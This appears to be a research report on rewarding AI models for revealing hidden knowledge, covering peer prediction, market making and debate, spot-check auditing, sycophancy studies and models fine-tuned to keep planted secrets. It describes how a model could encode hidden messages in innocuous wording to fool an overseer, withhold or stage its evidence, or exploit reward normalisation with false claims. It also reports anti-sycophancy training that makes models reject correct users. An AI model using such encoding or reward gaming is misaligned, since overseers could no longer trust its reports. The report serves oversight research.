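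Adding more peers doesn't change a model's reward if the share who catch a problem stays the same, because the reward is an average over peers. Suppose 10% of papers contain duplicated patients and the model always reports them. Its average reward per paper is 0.129 nats if half of its peers also catch the duplicates, 0.012 if one in twenty does, and 0.002 if one in a hundred does.

Diversity helps more, since a peer with different training may notice what the others miss. Peers may also react to a flaw they haven't identified. Duplicated patients make the blood test look too accurate, so a peer unaware of the duplicates might still call the results surprisingly good. Y would then help predict that peer's answer. But neither effect helps much when the model is far ahead of all its peers. Its most valuable knowledge is what none of them has found, and the further ahead it is, the less of that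 knowledge will show up in their answers. The slides also suggest hiring people as peers, which has the same problem if the model is ahead of people too.

The argument for diversity is also about what a model believes about its peers, but training depends on the rewards the model actually receives. If answers with and without Y score equally well on average, training favours neither, and even a small penalty for length would teach the model to leave Y out.

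The slides start from a different scheme, which does reward a model for knowing more than others. They illustrate it with a puzzle: how many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4, because going around the larger circle adds a turn to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say 3, but they won't guess that this person will say 4. The scheme therefore treats Alice as more expert than Bob if she predicts his answer better than he predicts hers.

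This would detect a model that knows Y, but only if everyone is honest. A respondent who predicts others accurately and answers the question at random is also hard to predict. Rewarding unpredictability would therefore encourage respondents to disagree for the sake of it, so Qiu and colleagues instead scored each answer using a separate predictor model.

### Subtracting the overseer's knowledge

Ordinary peer prediction also pays for telling the overseer things they already know. To avoid this, the overseer can pay for conditional mutual information, I(A; P | Z), where A is the model's answer and Z is everything the overseer already has. On a single question, the reward is

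ln Pr(P | A, Z) − ln Pr(P | Z).

Both of the predictor's forecasts now include the overseer's information, so the baseline is what the overseer could have predicted without the model.

Suppose a peer remarks in a review that the patients came from one hospital. A predictor that has seen nothing else gives this remark a probability of 20%, and an answer that mentions the single hospital raises it to 60%. Under ordinary peer prediction, the answer's reward is ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. But if the paper's abstract names the hospital and the overseer has read it, the predictor starts at 60%, and the answer's reward is ln(0.6/0.6), or 0.

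| Who else has the information | Ordinary peer prediction | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer and a peer | Pays | Pays nothing |
| A peer but not the overseer | Pays | Pays |
| The overseer but no peer | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Nobody | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

Subtracting the overseer's knowledge stops the reward from paying for restatement. It doesn't make the reward pay for the duplicated patients.

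### Scoring written reviews

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, built a method of this kind for written reviews. Their simpler method, the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM), scores a review by the log probability that a language model gives to a second reviewer's text after reading the first. The Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism (GSPPM) adds a synopsis that everybody has, such as the paper's abstract:

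1. GPT-4 rewrites both reviews in a standard format, to remove differences in style and summaries of the paper.
2. The predictor, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, reads the abstract and the first review. Its prompt asks it to write the second review.
3. The log probability that the predictor gives to the actual second review is the first reviewer's score.

This score leaves out the second term of the formula, ln Pr(P | Z), but the incentive is the same, because that term doesn't depend on what the first reviewer writes.

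Lu and colleagues consider reviewers who read a paper carefully, skim it or don't read it at all. They assume that a skimmer learns part of what a careful reader learns, and that the predictor's probabilities differ from the true ones by a relative entropy of at most ε. If the second reviewer is careful and honest, a careful and honest first reviewer can expect to outscore one who doesn't read the paper by at least I(A; P | Z) − ε. If skimming reveals only what the abstract contains, the careful reviewer has the same guaranteed lead over a skimmer. Under GPPM, by contrast, the skimmer earns something for repeating the abstract.

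To test this, they used 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine learning conference, because few reviewers were using AI then. They scored one human review against another, then replaced the first with a review by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and scored that against the second. The table gives the average fall in score over 500 trials. The last two columns estimate how often the human review would score higher, assuming the differences are normally distributed, which is roughly true.

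| Replacement | Average fall, GPPM | Average fall, GSPPM | Human review ahead, GPPM | Human review ahead, GSPPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 56% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 70% | 74% |

Including the abstract made it easier to tell human reviews from GPT-4's, as the theory predicts. But the human review scored higher only 64% of the time, so the score is a noisy basis for rewarding any single review, even if it works on average. The test also used only human reviews as the second review. A correct criticism from an AI reviewer would earn nothing if it was unrelated to what human reviewers wrote, and Kim and colleagues found many AI criticisms with no counterpart in any human review.

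*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to evaluate language models. Its score, GEM, subtracts the predictor's forecast without the review from its forecast with the review, and a version called GEM-S also gives the predictor a synopsis. The paper compares both with GPT-4o as a judge. Replacing human reviews with ones that Claude 3 Sonnet had made up from the abstract alone raised the judge's scores by 0.72 standard deviations and lowered GEM-S scores by 0.57. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review also raised the judge's scores but not those of GEM-S. On student reviews that an instructor had graded, however, the judge's scores correlated slightly better with the grades (0.54, against 0.48 for GEM-S).

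Xu and colleagues then compared language models with human reviewers on papers from ICLR 2023. When they subtracted only the abstract, several large models scored above the average human reviewer. When they also subtracted a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, human reviewers scored highest. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models repeat the authors' claims and admissions, which human reviewers tend to leave out. An overseer who has read the whole paper but puts only its abstract into the baseline would reward this repetition.

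The method also needs human-written reviews for comparison. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote every reference review, it might unfairly receive the highest score. This is another case of shared error, which subtracting the abstract doesn't remove.

All these scores rely on the predictor's probabilities. *PromptNCE* (2026) tests whether language models can estimate pointwise mutual information, the contribution of a single pair of texts, from prompts alone. It uses three datasets where people's answers supply the true values. Standard contrastive prompts, which make a model compare the true pair with alternatives, produced conditional probabilities that were too high. The paper's own prompts gave the best conditional probabilities on all three datasets, but they estimated pointwise mutual information little better than similar methods did. Improving the conditional probability, which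 is only one term of the formula, therefore doesn't guarantee a better reward.

### Subtracting what a model would have said

The overseer can also discount information already contained in another model's answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* to catch crowdworkers who copy answers from a language model. Ordinary peer prediction can reward copied answers because they agree with each other.

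One method changes the score that rewards agreement on the same question and penalizes agreement across different questions. The overseer has a model answer the questions too, and compares two questions only if the model gave both the same label. A worker who repeats the model's labels then agrees with other copiers as often across questions as on the same question, so the worker scores zero.

The same change removes the reward for following an irrelevant cue, if the overseer knows the cue. In the earlier example, two reviewers who say "flaw" whenever a paper has more than five authors score 0.5, while honest reviewers score 0.18. Suppose the overseer compares papers with more than five authors only with each other, and does the same for the remaining papers. Within each group, the two reviewers who follow the cue always agree, both on the same paper and across papers, so they score 0, while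 honest reviewers still score 0.18.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels from people, replacing some workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. For people's preferences between two AI answers, the method raised the chance that a genuine worker outscored a cheater to 85%, from 70% with the unconditioned score. For labelling offensive, hateful or toxic comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points, because the unconditioned score already did well.

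One sample of a model's answers doesn't capture everything another copy of the model might say. Even when the overseer and the cheater used the same model, subtracting one sample of its answers left some correlation between the cheater's labels and other people's. More remained when they used different models. Zhang and colleagues prove that leftover correlation between low-effort answers can let someone gain by mixing them with honest ones.

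This suggests that an overseer of AI systems should subtract the typical answers of several models, so that agreement on a common misconception earns less. Agreement on a common truth would also earn less, which is acceptable if the overseer already has those models' answers.

### Paying for a change of mind

An overseer who wants to reward Y cannot rely on peers, but could reward the change in their own belief. If the report of duplicated patients raises the reviewer's probability of a serious flaw from 10% to 64%, the reward could be the relative entropy of the new belief with respect to the old one, which is 0.86 nats.

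The model earns this reward whether or not the reviewer's new belief is right. If it invents a statistical objection that persuades the reviewer to say 70%, it earns 1.03 nats, more than it earns for the true report. Approval at least rewards a model for agreeing with a reviewer who is right, but this reward does not. It is largest when the model overturns a confident belief, even a correct one.

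A model can also raise its reward by presenting its evidence in pieces. Suppose the overseer rewards the model for how far their probability moves, and the model has one argument that would raise it from 10% to 50% and another that would then lower it to 20%. Presenting both together moves the probability by 10 points, while presenting them one after the other moves it up 40 points and then down 30, for a total of 70.

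The overseer's new belief therefore has to be scored against the outcome or a substitute for it. If someone later establishes that the paper is sound, raising the reviewer's probability of a flaw from 10% to 70% changes the log score by ln(0.3/0.9), a loss of 1.10 nats. A peer's answer could replace the outcome, but then the system again gets no reward for knowledge that no peer shares. Another substitute is the overseer's belief after hearing the opposing arguments.

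### Market making and debate

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes training two models on this basis. One, the market maker, predicts what a person will believe about a question at the end of the procedure. The other, the trader, gives the person arguments and gets a larger reward the further each argument moves the market maker's prediction. The process continues until the predictions stop changing. The developers then keep the market maker and discard the trader.

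In the medical example, the market maker might first predict that the reviewer will end up at 10%. The trader points out the duplicated patients, and the prediction rises to 64%. If the paper's analysis excluded the duplicates, the trader can earn a reward by pointing that out, which brings the prediction back down. After enough training, the market maker should anticipate both arguments. An argument that the reviewer would later reject will then no longer move its prediction, so the trader will earn nothing for making it.

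This can reward knowledge that no peer has, as long as the person can follow the argument. But it can still reward persuasion. If a false argument convinces the person and no rebuttal would change their mind, the market maker will learn to predict the false belief. Hubinger acknowledges this, and hopes that letting later traders question earlier ones and inspect their internal reasoning would expose lies. In Christiano and colleagues' terms, the market maker is still a human simulator, though it simulates a much better informed human.

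The trader must also care only about its reward for the current step. Otherwise it could hold back information and release it gradually. Hubinger compares this withholding to a problem Paul Christiano found in Katja Grace's older proposal to pay a liar whenever their information changed your mind. Hubinger considers the requirement an advantage because verifying that a model ignores all later steps should be easier than verifying that its planning stops at the end of a conversation.

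A commenter on the proposal doubts that training would settle on the truth. Suppose a person wants to know how many of a very large number of coins landed heads, and estimates the total as the known heads plus half of the unknown coins. Each coin the trader reveals moves the estimate by half a head. If the market maker predicts the true total from the start, the trader never gets any reward, so it does better to reveal coins at random, which the market maker can't predict. Hubinger replies that such a trader accounts for how its behaviour shapes the market maker, which the proposal is meant to rule out. Both agree that ordinary training wouldn't guarantee that this is ruled out.

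Hubinger based the proposal on debate, which has two models argue for different answers and rewards the one that convinces a judge. According to the commenter, an important advantage of debate is that the judge can settle a long argument by examining a small part of it.

Suppose two models know the sum of 1,024 numbers, but the judge can only add two numbers at a time. One model states the total and the sums of the two halves. If the total is wrong, at least one half's sum is wrong too, and the other model picks that half. The first model then has to split that half the same way, and so on. After ten rounds they reach a single number that the judge can check. In market making, the person has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the trader would have to go through all the numbers.

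Hubinger answers that the person could trust the market maker on smaller sums, since training should make those correct first. The commenter accepts this for arithmetic but doubts that most questions break down into simpler ones as neatly, and warns that arguments might then support each other in a circle. The reward in debate also depends on what convinces the judge, which is a weakness. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models as an alternative to having a judge decide.

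### Usefulness to another AI system

A second AI system could replace the person whose beliefs change. In Christiano and colleagues' thought experiment about the diamond, the overseer could show the second system the camera footage and reward the reporter for answers that help that system predict something the camera doesn't show, such as the reading of a scale under the diamond. The human simulator bases its answer on the same footage, so its "yes, the diamond is there" adds nothing, while the direct translator's "no" improves the prediction. This reward would distinguish the two reporters even where a human overseer can't.

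The counterexample is a reporter that gives people the answers they expect and hides the useful information in its wording. It could output "the diamond is there" when the diamond is safe and "the diamond is still there" when it is gone. The second system would learn the code and make good predictions, while the overseer would take both sentences to mean that the diamond is safe. With ten such choices of wording, an innocent-looking reply could carry any of 1,024 messages.

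Having another model rewrite the answers, as Lu and colleagues do, would destroy many such codes. A second system would also be less likely to learn a code if it weren't trained alongside the reporter. But if a code survives and earns the same reward as plain language, neither measure would push the reporter toward plain language.

In 2026, researchers looking for ways to measure truth-seeking in language models scored the models' answers to open-ended questions by how much each answer helped a predictor model forecast outside information, such as the results of relevant web searches. Scores from different predictor models agreed poorly, and they had no correlation with the answering models' positions on LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes between answers. The researchers suspect that accidental links between individual words swamped any real information.

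People's votes are a poor measure of truth, so the lack of correlation isn't decisive. The disagreement between predictors is more serious, because the reward for an answer would depend heavily on which predictor the overseer chose. Xu and colleagues found much closer agreement between predictors. Their rankings of reviewing ability from an 8-billion-parameter predictor had a correlation of 0.93 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family. Their texts were more alike, because they compared reviews of the same paper and standardised the wording first. Without that step, the correlation between GEM scores and the instructor's grades fell from 0.43 to 0.30.

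### The value of an answer to a decision-maker

When outcomes are available for at least a sample of cases, the overseer can measure directly what a model adds to their own judgment. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of a piece of information V to someone who already makes decisions D as

R(D and V) − R(D),

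where R is the best average payoff that an ideal decision-maker could get from the information in brackets. To estimate it, they train one statistical model to predict the outcome from people's decisions alone and another to predict it from those decisions and V. They then compare the payoffs from acting on each model's predictions.

Here information is scored against the outcome instead of a peer, so an AI system gets full credit for information that nobody else has and none for repeating what the person already used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a similar definition and points out that a more accurate AI system may be no more useful to an expert if it has improved only at things the expert already knew. Conversely, a fact that is worth little alone may be valuable when combined with what the expert knows.

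Guo and colleagues tested their measure with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI prediction. People saw six features of each house, but two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI model used all six features and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But by their measure, someone who already made the best possible use of people's estimates could reduce their error by 4.6 percentage points with the first model's predictions, and by only 2.0 with the second's.

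People's errors fell slightly more with the first model, by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0 with the second. The difference was larger when the display highlighted the features that supplied information missing from people's own estimates. Errors then fell by 6.9 points with the first model and 5.3 with the second. A standard explanation of the AI's prediction gave no such benefit.

The gap between available and used information was larger in existing data on deepfakes, where 5,524 people had judged whether videos were genuine. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value that an ideal decision-maker could have extracted from everything available, while people's own judgments contained about 15%. When people revised their judgments after seeing the AI's predictions, their figure rose only to about 30%. If the overseer had rewarded the AI for that improvement,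 it would have received little credit for most of what it contributed. Rewarding it for what an ideal user could have done with its predictions would have given it full credit, but the overseer would have needed to know which videos were fake.

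## Telling hidden knowledge from manufactured contrarianism

An overseer with the correct answers to a set of test questions can tell whether a reward has drawn out hidden knowledge or produced manufactured contrarianism. The overseer compares how often the trained model disagrees with the baseline when the baseline is wrong and when it is right. A model with better information disagrees mostly when the baseline is wrong, while a model that disagrees because it was rewarded for disagreeing also does so when the baseline is right.

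### The departure test

Suppose the overseer is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A selective model disagrees with the overseer on 5 questions and is right each time, so its accuracy is 95%. An overeager model disagrees on 15 questions and is right on the same 5 but wrong on the other 10, so its accuracy is 85%. The table adds a model that contradicts the overseer on a random 15% of questions.

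| Model | Departs when the overseer is wrong | Departs when the overseer is right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 50% (5 of 10) | 0% (0 of 90) | 95% |
| Overeager | 50% (5 of 10) | 11% (10 of 90) | 85% |
| Random | 15% | 15% | 78% |

If the reward counted only surprise, the overeager model would score three times as high as the selective one and no higher than the random one. Its disagreements do contain information, since it disagrees with the overseer 4.5 times as often when the overseer is wrong as when the overseer is right. But an overseer who adopted all its answers would do worse than one who ignored it.

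Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a break-even rule for models that reconsider their own first answers, and it works for any baseline. If the baseline has accuracy a, and the model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and overturns a share k of its right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak.

If the overseer is right 90% of the time and the model corrects half of the overseer's wrong answers, the model can overturn at most 5.6% of the right ones before it does net harm. If the overseer is right 99% of the time, with the same correction rate, the limit falls to 0.5%.

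The test also needs many baseline errors. If a model corrects 5 of 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true correction rate runs from 19% to 81%. Collecting 100 errors from an overseer who is right 90% of the time takes about 1,000 questions.

### What else an experiment has to rule out

A good result on this test shows that the model has information the overseer lacks, but not that the reward led the model to reveal it. The model might have learned the answers during training, or might already have been willing to give them. Researchers therefore need evidence from before training that the model had the knowledge and didn't report it. They could ask the same questions without a user's opinion attached, or train a classifier on the model's internal states. They also have to withhold the test answers from every stage of training, including the choice of which version of the model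 to keep.

Another check is to count how often the model gives each answer. A model that always answers "true" never changes its answer under pressure from a user, but its answers carry no information.

The users in the experiment also have to be right some of the time, so that the model doesn't learn to disagree every time. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses each trivia question twice in training, once with a user who believes a wrong answer and once with a user who believes the right one. The favoured reply disagrees with the first user and agrees with the second. A control group of models trains on the same prompts with the favoured and rejected replies shuffled at random, which shows how much of any change comes from the extra training itself.

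Researchers can test for sycophancy on matters of opinion, where there is no right answer to check, by presenting both sides. The model in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) agreed 90% of the time with users who said that books are better than movies, and disagreed about as often with users who said the reverse. The agreement alone would look sycophantic, but the two results together suggest that the model had a stable preference for books. On other topics it agreed with whichever side the user took.

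### Planting a secret

The most direct way to know what a model is hiding is to put it there. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- One follows an instruction that reaches it in an encoded form, but won't reveal what the instruction is.
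- One gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender, but denies knowing the user's gender.

They first checked that the models had learned their secrets. On questions whose answers depend on the user's gender, for example, the fine-tuned model did about as well as an ordinary model that had been told the gender, while the original model scored close to chance.

A smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret. Asking directly rarely worked, because the models had been trained to resist such questions. The best methods made the model continue a text that someone else had begun. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In another, the model wrote the user's next message, on the theory that it had learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. These methods succeeded over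 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. They did much worse on the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

Reading the models' internal states also helped the auditor, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its internal states may not reveal it. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor the same kind of readings from the original models. These mostly didn't help, so the useful signal came from the planted secret. Elicitation methods need controls like this because a model with no secret can also complete the sentence "My secret is:".

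Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that these secrets are simple, that they came from a single round of fine-tuning, and that a person might uncover them just by talking to the model. The censored Qwen3 models described earlier are a more natural case, because their developer trained them to withhold facts for its own reasons.

Researchers could test the rewards in this report on models with planted secrets. They could train a model to hide a fact, train it further with peer prediction or the Bayesian truth serum, and count how often it volunteers the fact. They could give the same reward training to a model with no secret and count how often it makes one up. They could also vary how many of the model's peers know the fact, since a peer-based reward should fail when none of them do.

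### When models stop listening to correct users

Several studies have measured whether training against sycophancy makes models reject users who are right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly and had a simulated user tentatively suggest the correct answer. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples accepted 27 to 47% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted 65 to 80%.

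A model isn't obviously wrong to reject a suggestion from a user who gives no evidence and admits to being unsure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested pressure and evidence separately. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. A good model should keep its answer under pressure and correct it when given the note.

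Four small open models were trained with DPO to resist pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the training reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced how often the model corrected its mistakes after reading the note by 54 points. On questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training improved both behaviours, so teaching a model to resist pressure doesn't always make it worse at correcting its mistakes.

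On three of the four question sets, the two Llama models and Gemma resisted pressure more after the training but lost some justified updating, though several of these losses were only a few points. Qwen3, which rarely gave in before the training, gave in more after it. Training on both goals at once failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Before any training, all four models used a note less when the user presented it as their own claim. Training such models to discount users further may therefore be a correction in the wrong direction.

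Lee found an even clearer trade-off by adjusting the internal activations of Qwen3-4B. The model answered multiple-choice questions, and then a user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Without the adjustment, the model abandoned 6.1% of its right answers and corrected 13.8% of its wrong ones. With it, the model abandoned none of its right answers but corrected only 1.5% of its wrong ones, and overall accuracy didn't improve. The adjustment would have looked completely successful if the test had counted only abandoned right answers.

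Those answers came without any reasoning, and room to reason makes a large difference. When Lee allowed Qwen3-4B only 96 tokens (word fragments) to respond to the user's doubt, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The user supplied no information, so the improvement came from the model's own reasoning. Some of what looks like giving in to pressure is useful reconsideration that a short reply limit hides.

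Instructions can cause a different kind of overcorrection. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), telling models not to be swayed by the user often reduced wrong answers that matched the user's belief. But it also made DeepSeek and Doubao, with reasoning switched off, replace about a fifth of their correct answers with expressions of uncertainty. The departure test should therefore count "I don't know" separately, because a model can avoid sycophancy by not answering.

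None of these studies used BTS or peer prediction as the reward, so they show only that overcorrection is a common side effect of trying to reduce sycophancy. Still, they suggest it would be unwise to assume that BTS and peer prediction avoid it.

Hu (2026) points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that a revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right. A filter that discards a model's bad revisions can therefore only be as good as the model's knowledge of its own correctness. The best available signals, such as the model's confidence, ranked a right answer above a wrong one between 64% and 89% of the time, depending on the model and questions. A filter using these signals would be useful, but it would still let through many harmful revisions or block many good ones.

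### Auditing surprising claims

In practice an overseer won't have answers to every question, but they can often check a few. Suppose a surprising claim earns g if nobody checks it and costs L if a check finds it false. If the overseer checks a share p of claims, a false claim has an expected reward of

(1 − p)g − pL,

which is negative once p exceeds g / (g + L). With g = 1 and L = 9, the overseer needs to check just over 10% of claims. The penalty supplies what was missing when the journal paid for real flaws and ignored false alarms.

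This assumes that a check always exposes a false claim. If it does so only half the time, the required rate doubles to 20%. The overseer also has to check at the required rate within each category of claim that the model can distinguish. An overseer who checks 20% of claims about code and none about clinical data gives the model no reason to be honest about clinical data.

More frequent checking also discourages true claims in which the model has limited confidence. If a claim that survives a check still earns g, and the model assigns it a probability q of being true, its expected reward is g − p(1 − q)(g + L). With the same g and L, a claim has a positive expected reward at a 20% checking rate if q is above 50%, and at a 50% rate if q is above 80%. The model that found duplicated patients and put the chance of a serious flaw at 64% would not report the flaw if the journal checked more than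 about 28% of claims. The overseer can therefore use the checking rate to set how confident a model must be before it makes a claim.

Standard GRPO would invalidate this calculation because it divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group of answers. Suppose the overseer checks every answer to 20% of the questions, and in each group some answers make a false claim while the rest make no claim and earn 0. A false claim earns 1 on an unchecked question and −9 on a checked one. The division makes those two gaps the same size, so training favours false claims because they score higher on 80% of questions. To prevent this, the overseer would have to check more than half the questions, however large the penalty. Without the division, the 10% threshold applies again.

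### Whether peer prediction helps an auditor

An overseer who can check some answers still has to decide how to reward the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that a flat fee is better than peer prediction for this. They had in mind students grading essays, some of which a teaching assistant regrades. A student can read an essay carefully or glance at an irrelevant feature that every other student will also see, such as its length.

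The two reviewers from the peer prediction section show the problem. A reviewer who reads carefully is right 80% of the time, and one who judges by the number of authors is right 50% of the time. Suppose the effort of reading a paper is equivalent to losing 0.06 in reward, and the reviewer earns 1 for each checked verdict that is correct.

With a flat fee for unchecked papers, reading increases a reviewer's expected pay by 0.3 for each paper the journal checks. This covers the cost of reading if the journal checks at least 20% of papers, whatever the other reviewer does.

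Now suppose the journal scores unchecked papers by agreement on the same paper minus agreement across papers. Honest reviewers earn 0.18 for each unchecked paper, while reviewers who both follow the number of authors earn 0.5. Honest reading then pays both reviewers more only if

0.3p − 0.06 > 0.32(1 − p),

which means checking more than 61% of papers. Peer prediction does have one advantage here. If the other reviewer is already reading honestly, reading is worthwhile even without checks. But the reviewers would still both gain by switching to the irrelevant cue together.

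Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that peer prediction never lowers the required checking rate if reporting the shared cue is an equilibrium that earns a higher reward than honest reporting when reading takes no effort and nobody checks. They show that many existing schemes meet this condition when the cue is uniformly distributed and everyone sees the same one.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, try to "refute, or at least qualify" this result. They object that the theorem practically assumes its conclusion, since a scheme that rewards a shared cue more than honesty is bound to need heavy checking. They also object that it fixes the size of the rewards, although an overseer can check less often by raising the reward for a correct checked answer. In the example, multiplying that reward by ten lowers the required rates to 2% with the flat fee and 11% with peer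 prediction. The flat fee still needs less checking, but the difference matters less.

Their own simulations favour peer prediction. They paid 50 simulated workers according to rank and measured how much direct checking it would take to motivate the same effort. At a moderate effort level, scores based on mutual information motivated as much effort as checking slightly under half the tasks, and simple agreement motivated as much as checking more than 60%. However, simple agreement does well in that setting because the workers who made no effort answered at random, so they could agree only by chance.

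Xu, Zhang and colleagues concede that shared, low-effort signals could still be grounds for a very strong objection. Their example is people who judge AI answers by how authoritative the answers sound. Using language models as peers would probably make the problem worse, because they often share errors.

A later paper, *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019), reduces the number of audits needed by letting the checking rate depend on the grade a student reports. In one of its examples, three students grade each assignment, 80% of assignments are good, and graders are right 90% of the time. With a single checking rate for all reports, the teaching assistant must regrade half the assignments. Checking about 10% of "good" reports and 29% of "bad" ones reduces this to 18%. Students in this model earn a reward only when a check confirms their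 grade, so checking the rarer grade more often gives them a reason to report it when they see it. An overseer worried about false alarms would also want to check surprising claims more often.

An overseer can also combine checks against known answers with comparisons between peers. In *Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2018), a few workers answer questions with known answers, which reveals how accurate they are. The overseer then uses their other answers to estimate their peers' accuracy, and so on through the group. As Zarkoob and colleagues note, this requires workers to use the same strategy on every task, so a model that could recognise the test questions would defeat the method.

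### Correcting a group that is already wrong

Checking one answer may not be enough if the models then influence each other. Hu had groups of language models answer multiple-choice questions and revise their answers after seeing what the others chose. On TruthfulQA, groups that started mostly right reached the correct consensus 71 to 100% of the time, compared with 0 to 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. When a minority had the right answer on the hard questions, the majority outvoted it in at least 71% of cases. Neither increasing the group from 6 to 24 models nor mixing different models helped. Hu recommends bringing in new information, for instance from an outside verifier, before the models revise.

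Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, calculates how much outside checking a group can need to escape a wrong consensus. The group shares a record with 16 entries, 14 of them wrong. In an ordinary update, a model reads three random entries and overwrites another with the majority view of those three. In a check, the overseer replaces a random entry with the correct value.

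On average, nine checks bring the share of wrong entries below half, after which majority updates should favour the truth. But the chance of full recovery is then only 52%, because some checks are made on entries that were already correct and random updates can move a nearly even record either way. A 95% chance of recovery requires 23 checks, more than the number of entries.

Gupta also ran the process with two small OpenAI models from 2025. GPT-4.1 mini almost always followed the majority, writing the wrong value 95 times out of 96 when two of the three entries it read were wrong. With 12 checks, an average of 34% of its entries were still wrong at the end if the checks came first, and 60% if they were spread out. GPT-4.1 nano did worse with the checks first than with them spread out. With only 18 trials per condition, none of these differences was statistically significant, so the best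 timing remains unclear.

Gupta assigned the correct values at random, so the models could not have known them, and the experiment concerns how errors spread rather than what models know. It also restricts the overseer to correcting one random entry at a time. Checking each entry once would fix the whole record in 16 checks, or the overseer could look up the correct value once and copy it to every entry. Similarly, an overseer using peer prediction can score every model's answer against the checked result, instead of correcting one model and letting its mistaken peers determine its reward.
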